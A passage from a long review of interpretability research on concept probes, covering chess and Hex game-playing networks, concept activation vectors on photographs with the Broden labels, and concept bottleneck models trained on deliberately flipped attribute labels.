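Probes never recovered some concepts, most of them involving pawns. One is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop, which matters because those pawns can block the bishop. McGrath and colleagues point out that there are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe may need many weights to count them, which the penalty discourages. The rule also applies only when the player has exactly one bishop, a condition that would be hard to reproduce with a linear probe. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether AlphaZero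 represents the concept.

### Positions where the probe and Stockfish disagree

When a probe trained on comments makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the error came from the probe, the network or the reviewer. A rule determines the label from the board itself, so researchers can look for what the boards with the worst errors have in common.

McGrath and colleagues did this for Stockfish's total score, using layer 10 of the fully trained network. They picked out the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction favored White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

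The explanation is probably that the two programs search differently. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take back. On a simple count of pieces, White is far behind, but only for one move. Stockfish looks further ahead during an exchange, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of the exchange, so its network has to anticipate what comes next. If so, the probe mispredicted Stockfish's score because AlphaZero's activations contained information that the score leaves out.

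The outliers could also arise because a penalised probe tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which causes large errors on extreme scores. Human players rarely continue for long when they are a queen down, so many of the extreme scores in their games could come from the middle of queen exchanges. McGrath and colleagues partly address this. When they plotted the activations so that similar ones lay close together, the outliers clustered, and many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained no outliers. They also report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried. But the evidence is a dozen positions, and they don't say how often White could capture the queen in other positions with similar scores.

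The probe for "mate threat" gives some support to the idea that the network looks ahead. The label is positive if the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn, so it depends on a move that nobody has made. The probe's accuracy rose throughout the network.

### What a rule leaves open

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that Stockfish 8 is an arbitrary standard. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would give different scores, and no grandmaster evaluates positions exactly as Stockfish 8 does. The choice of engine hardly matters for a pin, but it matters for "threats", a score that combines a list of threats with a judgement of how serious each one is. If a probe predicts this score poorly, the network may not have computed the threats, or it may weigh them differently from Stockfish. Probes did well on narrower concepts, such as whether a player can capture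 the queen, which suggests that the network computes at least some of the threats.

Programs also contain mistakes. The preprint's list of concepts defines a "double pawn" as a file with "one or more" pawns of a given colour, but chess players mean two or more. This is probably a slip in the description, but if the code did the same, nearly every board would get a positive label. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the rules seemed to miss discovered checks, where one piece moves out of the way and another gives check, so the researchers added a condition for them. They warn that further corrections could affect every result in the study, because the rules also determined which positions they sampled. Such errors are easier to fix than a reviewer's omissions, but a wrong rule is wrong in the same way on every board, so more data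 will not average the error out.

Some labels in the AlphaZero study depend on what the human player did next, not just on the position. For each of eight squares, a concept records whether a capture on that square "had happened according to the game data", that is, whether the player went on to make it. Two players could reach the same position and produce different labels, so these concepts have more in common with reviewers' comments than with the bishop pair.

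A list of rules can also leave out most of what a network does. Many concepts became no easier to predict after about layer 10, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that their list mainly describes the earlier layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches for concepts people do not already have.

Even a perfect rule cannot separate a concept from the things that tend to occur with it. McGrath and colleagues give an example from the first layer, where activations should respond only to small patterns around one square. One activation near the centre of the board responds to a row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3. Over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games, it also correlated with rooks in the corners, because that row mostly occurs in the opening, before the rooks have moved. This correlation comes from the games, so testing a probe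 on new positions from similar games doesn't help.

In chess, it is often impossible to apply the usual remedy of changing the concept and leaving everything else alone. For example, a player's queen may stand between their king and an enemy rook that could capture the queen. Moving the queen off the line makes it safe from the rook but leaves the king in check. Removing the rook avoids the check but changes the material. Researchers could change the network's activations instead of the board, but McGrath and colleagues worry that this might put the network into a state it never normally reaches, so that its later layers produce nonsense.

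### Hex: building boards around a concept

Another way to weaken such correlations is to construct the boards. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this for Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022). In Hex, two players take turns filling the hexagonal cells of a board. Black wins by connecting the top and bottom edges, and White by connecting the left and right. Pieces never move or leave the board. The researchers studied an existing agent trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9 × 9 board.

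The researchers chose nine concepts from guides for human players, each defined by a small pattern of cells. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can connect the pieces by filling the other. Seven of the concepts help a player to connect pieces or to block a connection. The other two, dead cells and captured cells, are places where playing is pointless. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. Finding every dead cell on a board is difficult in general, so the researchers used simple patterns that are known to produce one. Some boards labelled as having no dead cell could therefore contain one that these patterns miss.

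For each concept they generated 2,500 boards. They put the pattern somewhere on an empty board and scattered enemy pieces around it. For the negative examples, they kept the same statistics but moved the pattern's own pieces to random places. A probe therefore can't succeed by using the number of pieces or the stage of the game, as it might have with the Go comments. A drawback is that the boards may be unlike any the agent saw in training, although human games also differ from the agent's own.

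They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. They kept the real labels but shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, then trained new probes on the network's responses to the shuffled boards. A shuffled board contains the same information, but the cells of a bridge no longer form their usual pattern. Selectivity, here the drop in accuracy from real boards to shuffled ones, was low for the two concepts involving ladders. Ladders are forced sequences of moves, usually near an edge. Probes could detect these concepts easily even on shuffled boards, perhaps because patterns near an edge can appear in fewer places.

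Each concept came in two versions. In the short-term version, the pattern was already connected to the player's edges, so using it would win the game. In the long-term version, it wasn't. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because short-term concepts bear more directly on the next move, or because recognising them takes information from more of the board. The first explanation fits the idea that Go comments are easiest to predict from later layers because reviewers mention what matters now. Differences in abstraction can't explain the Hex result, because the pattern is the same in both versions.

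### Testing whether the Hex agent uses a concept

To test whether the agent could use the concepts it encoded, Lovering and colleagues created 100 more boards for each concept. They connected both players' pieces to the edges so that the game depended on the pattern. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two empty cells, and the agent must fill the other or lose. Without this setup, an agent that was winning comfortably might ignore the bridge and win some other way.

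By the end of training, the agent used all seven helpful concepts to win, and the probes could detect them. Surprisingly, performance on the behavioural tests began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues think that the search found the right moves first, and that the network absorbed the concepts as it learned to imitate the search. If so, a low probe score for the network does not show that the whole agent can't use a concept.

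The tests also have a correlated feature, because the opponent is about to complete a winning chain in every one. An agent that had only learned to block such chains might therefore pass them all. Pass rates differed between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern matters somewhat, but Lovering and colleagues describe the rates as similar. They also did not check whether the agent made mistakes on the same boards where the probe failed to detect the pattern.

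The probes detected dead and captured cells less well than the other concepts, and in 25% of the tests the fully trained agent still played on a cell that could not affect the result. A Hex teacher would call that a mistake, but the agent was rewarded for winning, however many moves it took, so wasting a move when the game is already won does not reduce its reward. In one won position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. It may fail to recognise dead cells, or it may recognise them and have no reason to avoid them. A better test would use boards where wasting a single move loses the game.

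The rule for a dead cell is correct here, because the cell really is irrelevant. People added the expectation that a good player will avoid it, which holds only if the player cares about efficiency.

### Changing the network's activations

Recent chess studies have used the kind of intervention that worried McGrath and colleagues, with random changes as a control. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained by AlphaZero's method. They worked out which move each layer of its network would produce if the later layers did nothing. In some puzzles a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong, often because the network replaced a sacrifice with a quiet move.

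The researchers suspected that the later layers favoured safety. To measure this, they took Stockfish 8's scores and calculated how much a layer's choice of moves would change each concept on average:

preference = sum over legal moves of P(move) × (concept after the move − concept before it)

This calculation would be impossible with comments because it needs a value for every position a legal move could lead to, including positions nobody has ever played. It showed that the later layers put more weight on king safety and on reducing the opponent's threats.

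Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activations so that the network put less weight on reducing those threats. They chose the direction of the change by calculating which small change in the activations would most affect the preference, rather than by using a probe. At the best layer, the share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The change also recovered 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles that the network had solved in a middle layer and then got wrong. Changes of the same size in random directions helped much less, so simply disturbing the network does not explain the improvement.

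It is less clear that the direction corresponds specifically to "opponent threats". Changes based on several other Stockfish concepts also did better than random ones. The best change solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore lost answers. It may have reduced a general tendency to play quiet moves, which happens to correlate with Stockfish's threat score.

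When a probe can read information from a network, interventions do not always show that the network uses it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes could detect the opponent's future moves even where replacing the relevant activations gave no conclusive evidence that the network relied on this information.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) separated encoding from use more directly. Its model, Maia-2, predicts the move a human player with a given rating would make. The rating is one of the model's inputs, so the same network can imitate a novice or an expert on the same board. The researchers wrote rules for 172 concepts and probed the network for them at 11 rating levels. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept the standard deviation between levels was only 0.57 percentage points. The network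 therefore encoded the concepts about as well when imitating a novice as when imitating an expert.

They then looked at positions where the model blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move at higher ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many simpler features without using labels, to get candidate features, and used the rule-based concepts to choose which ones to strengthen. The table shows the share of positions in which the model chose the best move.

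| Rating setting | No change (%) | Random steering (%) | Concept features strengthened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 |

Strengthening the chosen features hardly changed the accuracy of the probes, but it nearly tripled the share of best moves at the lowest ratings. This is good evidence that the rules pick out something that can affect the model's choice. It doesn't show that the features match the concepts exactly, since a feature that only accompanies a threat could also have pushed the model towards the right move. Retraining only the final layer to output the best move raised that share much further, to 82.8%, but this result is harder to interpret because the retraining supplied the correct answers and the layer may have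 learned new ways to use the activations.

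## Photographs: object labels and probes that learn the surroundings

Nobody has written a rule by hand that finds every horse in a set of photographs, so researchers who study image networks rely on people to mark the horses. People outlining the objects in a photograph have less reason than Go reviewers to skip the obvious ones, so missing labels should cause fewer problems here. Correlated features may cause more problems than they do in Go, because horses usually stand in fields and a probe trained to detect horses may learn to detect fields instead.

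### Broden and concept activation vectors

Many of the labels come from Broden, an image collection that David Bau and colleagues assembled in 2017 from four older ones. It covers nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours, textures and kinds of scene. People outlined the objects and parts, so a label for a horse also records where the horse is in the image. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, describe Broden as the most commonly used data set of its kind, and *CE-FAM* (2025) still calls it widely used.

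Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. Once a linear probe had given them the direction v for a concept, they calculated whether a small step along v would raise the network's score for a class:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v

Their measure, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), is the share of images for which the sensitivity is positive. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. A high score for "stripes" on the class "zebra" suggests that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras, provided that v represents stripes. If the striped training images had something else in common, v may represent that too, and TCAV cannot separate the two. The method is still in use, and *E-TCAV* (2026) takes its examples of stripes from Broden to test classes such as zebra and tiger.

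Some researchers also use the labels instead of asking people. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) searched image networks for meaningful directions without labels, then named each direction after the Broden concept whose outlines it matched best. A study like this would normally ask people whether the directions make sense. They had no human participants and instead used the annotations as "a proxy for human judgment", reasoning that people had originally produced and checked them.

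That is reasonable for a direction that picks out horses, but it works less well for one that picks out, say, the shadow under a parked car, which people would easily recognise but which may have no label. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of the annotations may count against methods that learn without labels, and they added an automatic measure of how similar the images in each group are. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the related problem that the cues that matter to a network may be too local, or too specific to one data set, for a fixed list of concepts to cover.

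### A horse probe trained without horses

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much a concept activation vector depends on the concept itself. They used ResNet50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They took the 148 Broden objects that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image area. For each object, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and tested the probe on 100 of each.

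The layer they probed has about 100,000 activations, arranged as 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. With so many activations and only 100 training images, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, and the probes did separate the training images perfectly for all 148 objects. The usual argument for linear probes, that they have little room to memorise, therefore doesn't apply. Testing on new images can rule out memorisation, but if most of the horses in those images are also standing in grass, a probe that detects grass instead of horses will still pass the test.

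To find out whether this happens, the researchers used the probe's own mistakes:

1. Train a horse probe in the usual way.
2. Run it on more images without a horse, and keep the ones it wrongly accepts until there are 50.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from the 50 horseless images used in the first step. None of its training images contains a horse.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which contain a horse.

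Over all 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and the second probes 74%, where guessing gives 50%. The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a vector represents its concept, and that correlated features account for much of ordinary probes' success. The first conclusion seems secure. If a probe can reach 74% accuracy without any horses in its training images, accuracy in that range can't show that a probe has learned horses. Label noise does not explain the result, since the same result could occur even if every outline in Broden were perfect.

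### Are the false positives only surroundings?

The second conclusion needs more support. The ordinary probes beat guessing by 31 points and the second probes by 24, but this does not mean that ordinary probes owe three quarters of their success to the surroundings. In an image of a horse in a field, either the horse or the field may be enough to give the right answer, so an ordinary probe could rely on the horse even though the field would also have worked.

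False positives may also share real parts of the concept. They are the first probe's errors, so they contain whatever it responds to, whether that is grass or legs. For "car", they mostly show roads and buildings, and for "building" the sky seems to matter. For "dog", however, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that the false positives probably share features of living animals. They define a spurious feature as one that predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Roads fit that definition because a car does not need one, but a dog has to be an animal, so a dog probe that responds to fur and legs is too broad but hasn't learned something irrelevant.

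A probe for dogs can score well just by detecting animals if most of the images without a dog show kitchens, streets and offices. If more of those images showed cats and sheep, the probe would have to detect what distinguishes dogs from other animals. This would make the annotations a much better test of the concept without changing how any image is labeled.

The similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret than it looks, because the two probes share their 50 ordinary negative images. The effect is easiest to calculate for a simpler probe, whose direction is just the difference between two averages:

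first direction = H − N, second direction = F − N

Here H, N and F are the average activations for the horse images, the ordinary negatives and the false positives. Suppose that the labels meant nothing and all three groups were random samples of the same images. Each average would then miss the true average by a random amount, with squared length s. With 100,000 activations, the three errors would be nearly perpendicular to one another. Each direction would have a squared length of 2s, and only the error in N would appear in both, so

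cosine similarity = s / (√2s × √2s) = 0.5.

Two probes that had learned nothing could therefore have a similarity of about 0.5. The study's logistic regression probes should show a similar effect, although it may be weaker, and a real difference between horse images and other images would also reduce it. A fair comparison would use a second probe trained on 50 randomly chosen horseless images and the same negatives, but the researchers do not report one. The 74% accuracy does not have this problem, because random errors in the training averages don't help a probe classify new images.

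### Testing whether a probe responds to the object

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues have other evidence that surroundings matter. Some of it comes from maps of how much each part of an image contributes to a probe's score. At each of the 49 positions on the grid, they multiply every activation by its weight, add up the results, and add 1/49 of the probe's constant, so that the 49 values sum exactly to the score. Maps for "car" often highlighted wheels and the road beneath them. Maps for "building" often highlighted an upper corner of the image, presumably because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

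They also tried removing the direction of the second probe from that of the first:

corrected v = v − (v · f) f

where v and f are the two directions, scaled to length 1. They then generated images that strongly activate each direction. For "car", the original direction produced vegetation and pieces of road, and these were much less prominent after the correction. The researchers present this as a promising idea, not a finished method. For "dog" it might remove the animal as well as the background.

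A more direct test is to change the images, much as sentences can be rewritten to vary such correlations in text. The researchers used Broden's outlines to keep the object and replace everything around it with a random image that does not contain the concept. They call the probe's accuracy on these images "hard accuracy". They also measured what share of the positive evidence in a probe's map falls inside the outline.

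They compared the ordinary probe with several alternatives. One is trained on the outlines to predict whether the object is present at each grid position. Another averages this probe with the ordinary one. They also trained versions that ignore position by summing each channel over the grid first, so each channel has one weight instead of 49. The table gives averages over five repetitions, so the ordinary probe's accuracy differs slightly from the 81% above.

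| Probe | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with random backgrounds (%) | Evidence inside the outline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary, ignoring position | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Trained on outlines, ignoring position | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |
| Average of both | 83.1 | 57.1 | 19.3 |
| Average of both, ignoring position | 84.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

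With random backgrounds, the ordinary probe did only slightly better than guessing. It should have done better if it had mainly learned legs and fur, or the parts of a car, so this is stronger evidence than the false positives that it learned the surroundings. Ignoring position improved all three of the ordinary probe's scores by about two points and had no drawback. Training on outlines helped more with random backgrounds but made the probe much worse on normal images. Averaging the two probes and ignoring position kept accuracy on normal images at 84.8% and raised it by 3.5 points on random backgrounds, where it was still 26 points lower than on normal images.

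Part of that gap may come from the cutting and pasting. An object that covers 1% of an image is hard to find in any setting, and a horse in the middle of a kitchen is unlike anything in the network's training data. Even the probe trained on outlines reached only about 60%. Pasting each horse into a different field would show how much the pasting itself lowers accuracy.

The share of evidence inside the outline also lacks a baseline, because the researchers do not report how much of the average image the objects cover. If the objects covered 16%, a probe that spread its evidence evenly would also place 16% of it inside the outline. In such a late layer, each position receives information from a large part of the image, so evidence just outside the outline may come from the object.

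Outlines can introduce their own correlated features. Outline-trained probes for different objects had an average similarity of 0.34 to one another, compared with 0.09 for ordinary probes. Their similarity fell to 0.06 when they ignored position. Photographers tend to put objects in the middle of the picture, so the probes may have partly learned position. The outline probe for "car" also responded mostly to shiny metal, which covers more of a car than the wheels do, although the wheels are arguably better evidence of a car.

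Another set of tests flips each image, removes its colour, adds noise or changes the background, and measures how much of the resulting change in activations lies along the probe's direction. A score of 1 means that none of it does. For background changes, the ordinary probe scored 0.938, or 0.957 if it ignored position, and the probes trained on outlines scored 0.990 and 0.993. The scores mean little by themselves, because a random direction, which represents nothing, would score about 0.997 on average, higher than all of these probes. This is because almost any two directions among 100,000 activations are nearly perpendicular.

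The researchers trained on between 10 and 250 images of each kind, and larger training sets improved the accuracy of both the ordinary probe and the one trained on outlines. More images can help because including a few horses on beaches makes the probe rely less on grass. In the Go study, more comments of the same kind would not have corrected the reviewers' omissions.

The probes had still learned something relevant to dogs. ResNet50 has more than a hundred dog-breed categories. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog", a step in the dog direction raised the scores of these categories about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other categories. Every kind of probe gave similar results. But in several other late layers, the dog categories did not stand out. The researchers think the directions were at fault, because concepts usually become easier to separate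 in later layers. They advise against choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone.

### The same concept in two sets of photographs

If a probe learns what usually surrounds an object, a different set of images should produce a different probe. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already found large differences of this kind in 2022. They used the same methods to explain a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, first with one part of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images), and then with another, Pascal (10,103 images).

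The first method predicts the network's output from the objects that annotators labeled in each image, and favours explanations with few objects. The most important objects for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20k, but a plaything and a road with Pascal. For "cornfield", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Missing labels cannot explain all of these differences, because Pascal does have a label for grandstands, which appears in its explanation of car showrooms. More probably, Pascal has few images resembling a hockey arena, so the method relied on accidental patterns.

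Labels for individual neurons also changed with the dataset, and 60 of the 123 neurons compared received very different labels. One was labeled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

For concept activation vectors, the researchers chose 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images. Probes for these concepts did well on both data sets, with an average ROC AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two data sets produced very different vectors for the same concept, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. The vectors for "ceiling" were among the more similar ones, at 0.27, while those for "rock" were at −0.02. The researchers suspect this is because the data sets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

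Two probes for the same object were therefore much less similar to each other than a horse probe was to a probe trained without horse images. The studies used different networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is consistent with the suspicion that shared training images account for part of the 0.62.

Two vectors with a low similarity may still represent the same thing. If hundreds of activations respond to ceilings, two probes may rely on different ones and both work, and small samples add random differences. Testing the ADE20k probe on Pascal's images would help settle this, because a good score would mean that both vectors represent ceilings. The difference still matters for TCAV, because its score depends on the vector's direction, not just on how well the vector separates images.

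Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images similar to those the network was trained on, but admit that this is hard because few large collections have concept labels. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism, that a concept's vector shifts with the example images, and they stop using concept vectors from inside the network under study. Instead, they find a concept in an image with a separate model that links images and text, cover that region, and measure how much the network's output changes.

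They compared their method and TCAV with a reference that covers up concepts, using segmented images to choose the region. On photographs of faces, TCAV's ranking of concepts had a correlation of 0.19 to 0.32 with the reference, depending on the network. On everyday scenes, the correlation was 0.03 to 0.12. Their method scored higher in every case, from 0.26 to 0.62. It has an advantage because it also works by covering things up, and the researchers ran a further experiment to address this. For the everyday scenes, software drew the segments, so the reference relied on human annotation only indirectly.

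### Concepts that are harder to learn than the scenes they explain

An explanation such as "the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets" seems to depend on the network being able to recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training linear probes for Broden's concepts on the activations of a ResNet18 and comparing the probes' average precision with the scene network's. Average precision is calculated by ranking images from highest score to lowest, finding the share of correct images among those ranked up to and including each correct one, and averaging these shares. They adjusted it as if every concept and scene occurred in one image out of 365, so that rare and common ones could be compared.

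The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. On a collection of bird photographs, where the concepts describe the birds and the classes are species, the medians were 2.3% and 65.9%. They also examined the five most important concepts in the explanations of ten randomly chosen scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder:

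| Concept | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| toilet | 39.9 |
| shower | 18.8 |
| countertop | 12.6 |
| bathtub | 11.1 |
| screen door | 9.6 |

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one, so Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far when they argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. Suppose that bathrooms always contained five particular objects, that other rooms contained none of them, and that a network could detect each object with 70% accuracy, with independent errors. A majority vote over the five detections would then identify bathrooms with 84% accuracy. Bathrooms would be easier to recognise than any of the objects, but an explanation based on those objects would still be correct.

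The comparison also favours scenes. The scene scores came from a network trained specifically to recognise scenes, whereas the concept probes used activations from a network trained on ImageNet. Using activations from a scene network instead made no significant difference. However, a linear probe on existing activations still differs from a whole network trained to find a concept such as toilets.

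Some of the low scores may come from the labels. Tokas and colleagues found that 27 of the 170 Broden concepts they used had unreliable labels, including "eye", "mouth", "clock" and "faucet". They had expected that their image-and-text model did not understand these concepts, but when they looked at the images, they found that the labels were wrong. They used a later, repackaged version of Broden made of cropped images, so the errors may come from the cropping rather than from the people who drew the outlines. Either way, a researcher who looked only at the probe's scores would have blamed the model.

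It is safest to seek more support for a concept with a score of 10% before including it in an explanation. The network may have used the concept itself or something that occurs with it, such as white tiles.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether people can follow such explanations. They recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most participants knew little about machine learning. For each of ten images, participants marked which listed concepts were present, received scores for four possible scenes based on their answers, and guessed which scene the network had chosen. One group received ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

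| Explanation | Concepts recognised (%) | Correct guesses (%) | Median time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example images | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

With longer lists, participants took more time and missed more of the concepts. The accuracy of their guesses hardly changed, and was barely better than that of people who had only examples. The standard deviations for the guesses were 22 to 30 percentage points, so the small differences between groups mean little. The task was also easier than using a real explanation, because the researchers included only images for which the explanation gave the network's actual answer.

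Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, though several of the methods they examined use hundreds or more. The limit comes mainly from a second part of the study, in which participants were told how accurate explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts were and chose the one they preferred. The options with 8, 16 and 32 concepts together received 82% of the votes, and the option with 64 received 6%. No participant had to recognise concepts from a list of 64, and accuracy at guessing did not fall between 8 and 32. The limit therefore reflects what people with little background prefer, and the paper notes that a developer looking for a fault in a model might accept a longer list.

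The recognition figures also point to a possible problem with using Broden in place of human judgement. Even with only eight concepts to check, participants missed more than a quarter of those the annotators had marked as present. The participants were paid online workers who may have been less careful than the annotators, and some of the objects may have been tiny. But the annotators searched the whole picture, so their labels may include things an ordinary viewer would not notice.

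## Concept bottleneck models: what wrong labels do when they are trained in

The studies of Go, chess and photographs compared labels with already trained networks, so a wrong label could distort the comparison but not the network. A concept bottleneck model is trained partly on the labels, so wrong labels can affect the network itself. Researchers can add errors at a known rate and measure the effect on the trained model.

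### How the bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described a simple way to turn an ordinary neural network into a model of this kind. One part, g, takes an input x and predicts a fixed list of concepts that people have labelled, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. A second part, f, predicts the class from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

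Since f never receives the image, a person can read ĉ to see what the prediction depended on and can correct any errors in ĉ. If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken an artefact in an x-ray for a bone spur, she can change the bone spur value and have f recalculate the diagnosis.

There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the human labels. In sequential training, f learns from g's predictions once g is trained. In joint training, f and g learn together by minimizing a weighted sum of the class and concept errors.

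The usual test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. Koh and colleagues' independent model misidentified the species in 24.0% of photographs, their sequential model in 24.3% and their joint model in 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck models got about 3% of the attributes wrong.

### Flipping labels at known rates

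In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each attribute label independently with a fixed probability, then trained models on the resulting labels. Their main experiments used independent training. The table gives the results for CUB.

| Labels flipped (%) | Attributes right (%) | Species right (%) | Species right after correcting every attribute (%) |
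|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| 20 | 91.6 | 50.3 | 95.7 |
| 30 | 89.1 | 23.3 | 89.4 |
| 40 | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 |

In the last column, a person supplies every attribute, so g no longer matters and any remaining errors come from f. With 30% of labels flipped, f still works well when its input is right but does badly on g's predictions, partly because it was trained on the flipped labels instead of those predictions. Sequential training avoids this mismatch and raised species accuracy at 30% from 23.3% to 47.0%. At 40%, f is badly damaged too, and even with every attribute corrected, the model does worse than the clean model did without corrections.

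The second data set, AwA2, has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Class accuracy fell more slowly there, from 86.5% to 77.1% with 30% of labels flipped, and to 41.9% with 40% flipped. One likely reason is that AwA2 has hundreds of photographs per class, while CUB has about 30 per species for training. If each label has less than a 50% chance of being flipped, it is still usually right, so errors average out given enough examples. At a flip rate of 40%, wrong labels outnumber right ones about 10% of the time in a group of 30, but almost never in a group of several hundred.

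Wrong class labels do much less harm than wrong attributes. In Park and colleagues' comparison, flipping only the attributes lowered accuracy almost as much as flipping both attributes and class labels. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports similar robustness to wrong class labels on artificial puzzle boards. With 30% of the class labels flipped, a bottleneck model lost about five percentage points and an ordinary network about twenty.

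Missing labels may also be fairly harmless if the training procedure treats them as missing. In *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), hiding 90% of the concept labels in one data set left class accuracy essentially unchanged and lowered concept accuracy by 1.8 points. In the Go study, by contrast, an atari that the reviewer did not mention was labelled "no". Labelling it "unknown" might have done less damage, although reviewers' omissions, unlike the hidden labels, are not random.

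### Which attributes suffer

Wrong labels reduced accuracy much more on some attributes than on others. Park and colleagues called an attribute "susceptible" if its accuracy fell by more than the average, and about 23% of attributes qualified. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66.5% on these attributes and 99.0% on the rest. With 40% flipped, it was 39.6% and 98.6%. Some gap follows from the definition, but similar attributes were susceptible each time the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips. For 189 of the 200 species, the five attributes with the most influence on f were all susceptible.

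Park and colleagues suggest that these attributes are more ambiguous, and that noise makes rare ones harder to learn. The second explanation fits the numbers well. If 10% of birds have an attribute, flipping 40% of the labels leaves 42% of photographs labeled "yes", and only one in seven of those labels is correct. A network trained on them might predict "no" in most uncertain cases. Its predictions would then nearly always be right for attributes a species lacks but often wrong for those it has, which could explain how accuracy on susceptible attributes fell below 50%. It would also explain how accuracy could average 85.4% when the network almost completely failed to identify birds.

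The proposed repair combines sharpness-aware minimisation during training, which favours weights that can change slightly with little increase in error, with a later step in which a person corrects the attributes the model is least certain about. On CUB, sharpness-aware minimisation raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, but it helped even more with clean labels, from 74.3% to 79.0%. On AwA2, by contrast, the gain grew from 1.3 points with clean labels to 4.7 points with 40% flipped. It is therefore unclear how much the method protects against label noise in particular and how much it improves training in general.

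Choosing which attributes to correct made a bigger difference. With 20% of labels flipped and ordinary training, correcting ten random attributes per photograph raised accuracy to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain attributes raised it to 82.0%. Using both parts of the repair raised it to 85.1%. With 40% of labels flipped, the same combination reached only 12.4%. The method also needs someone who knows the correct attributes when the model is in use.

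### Training on preferences

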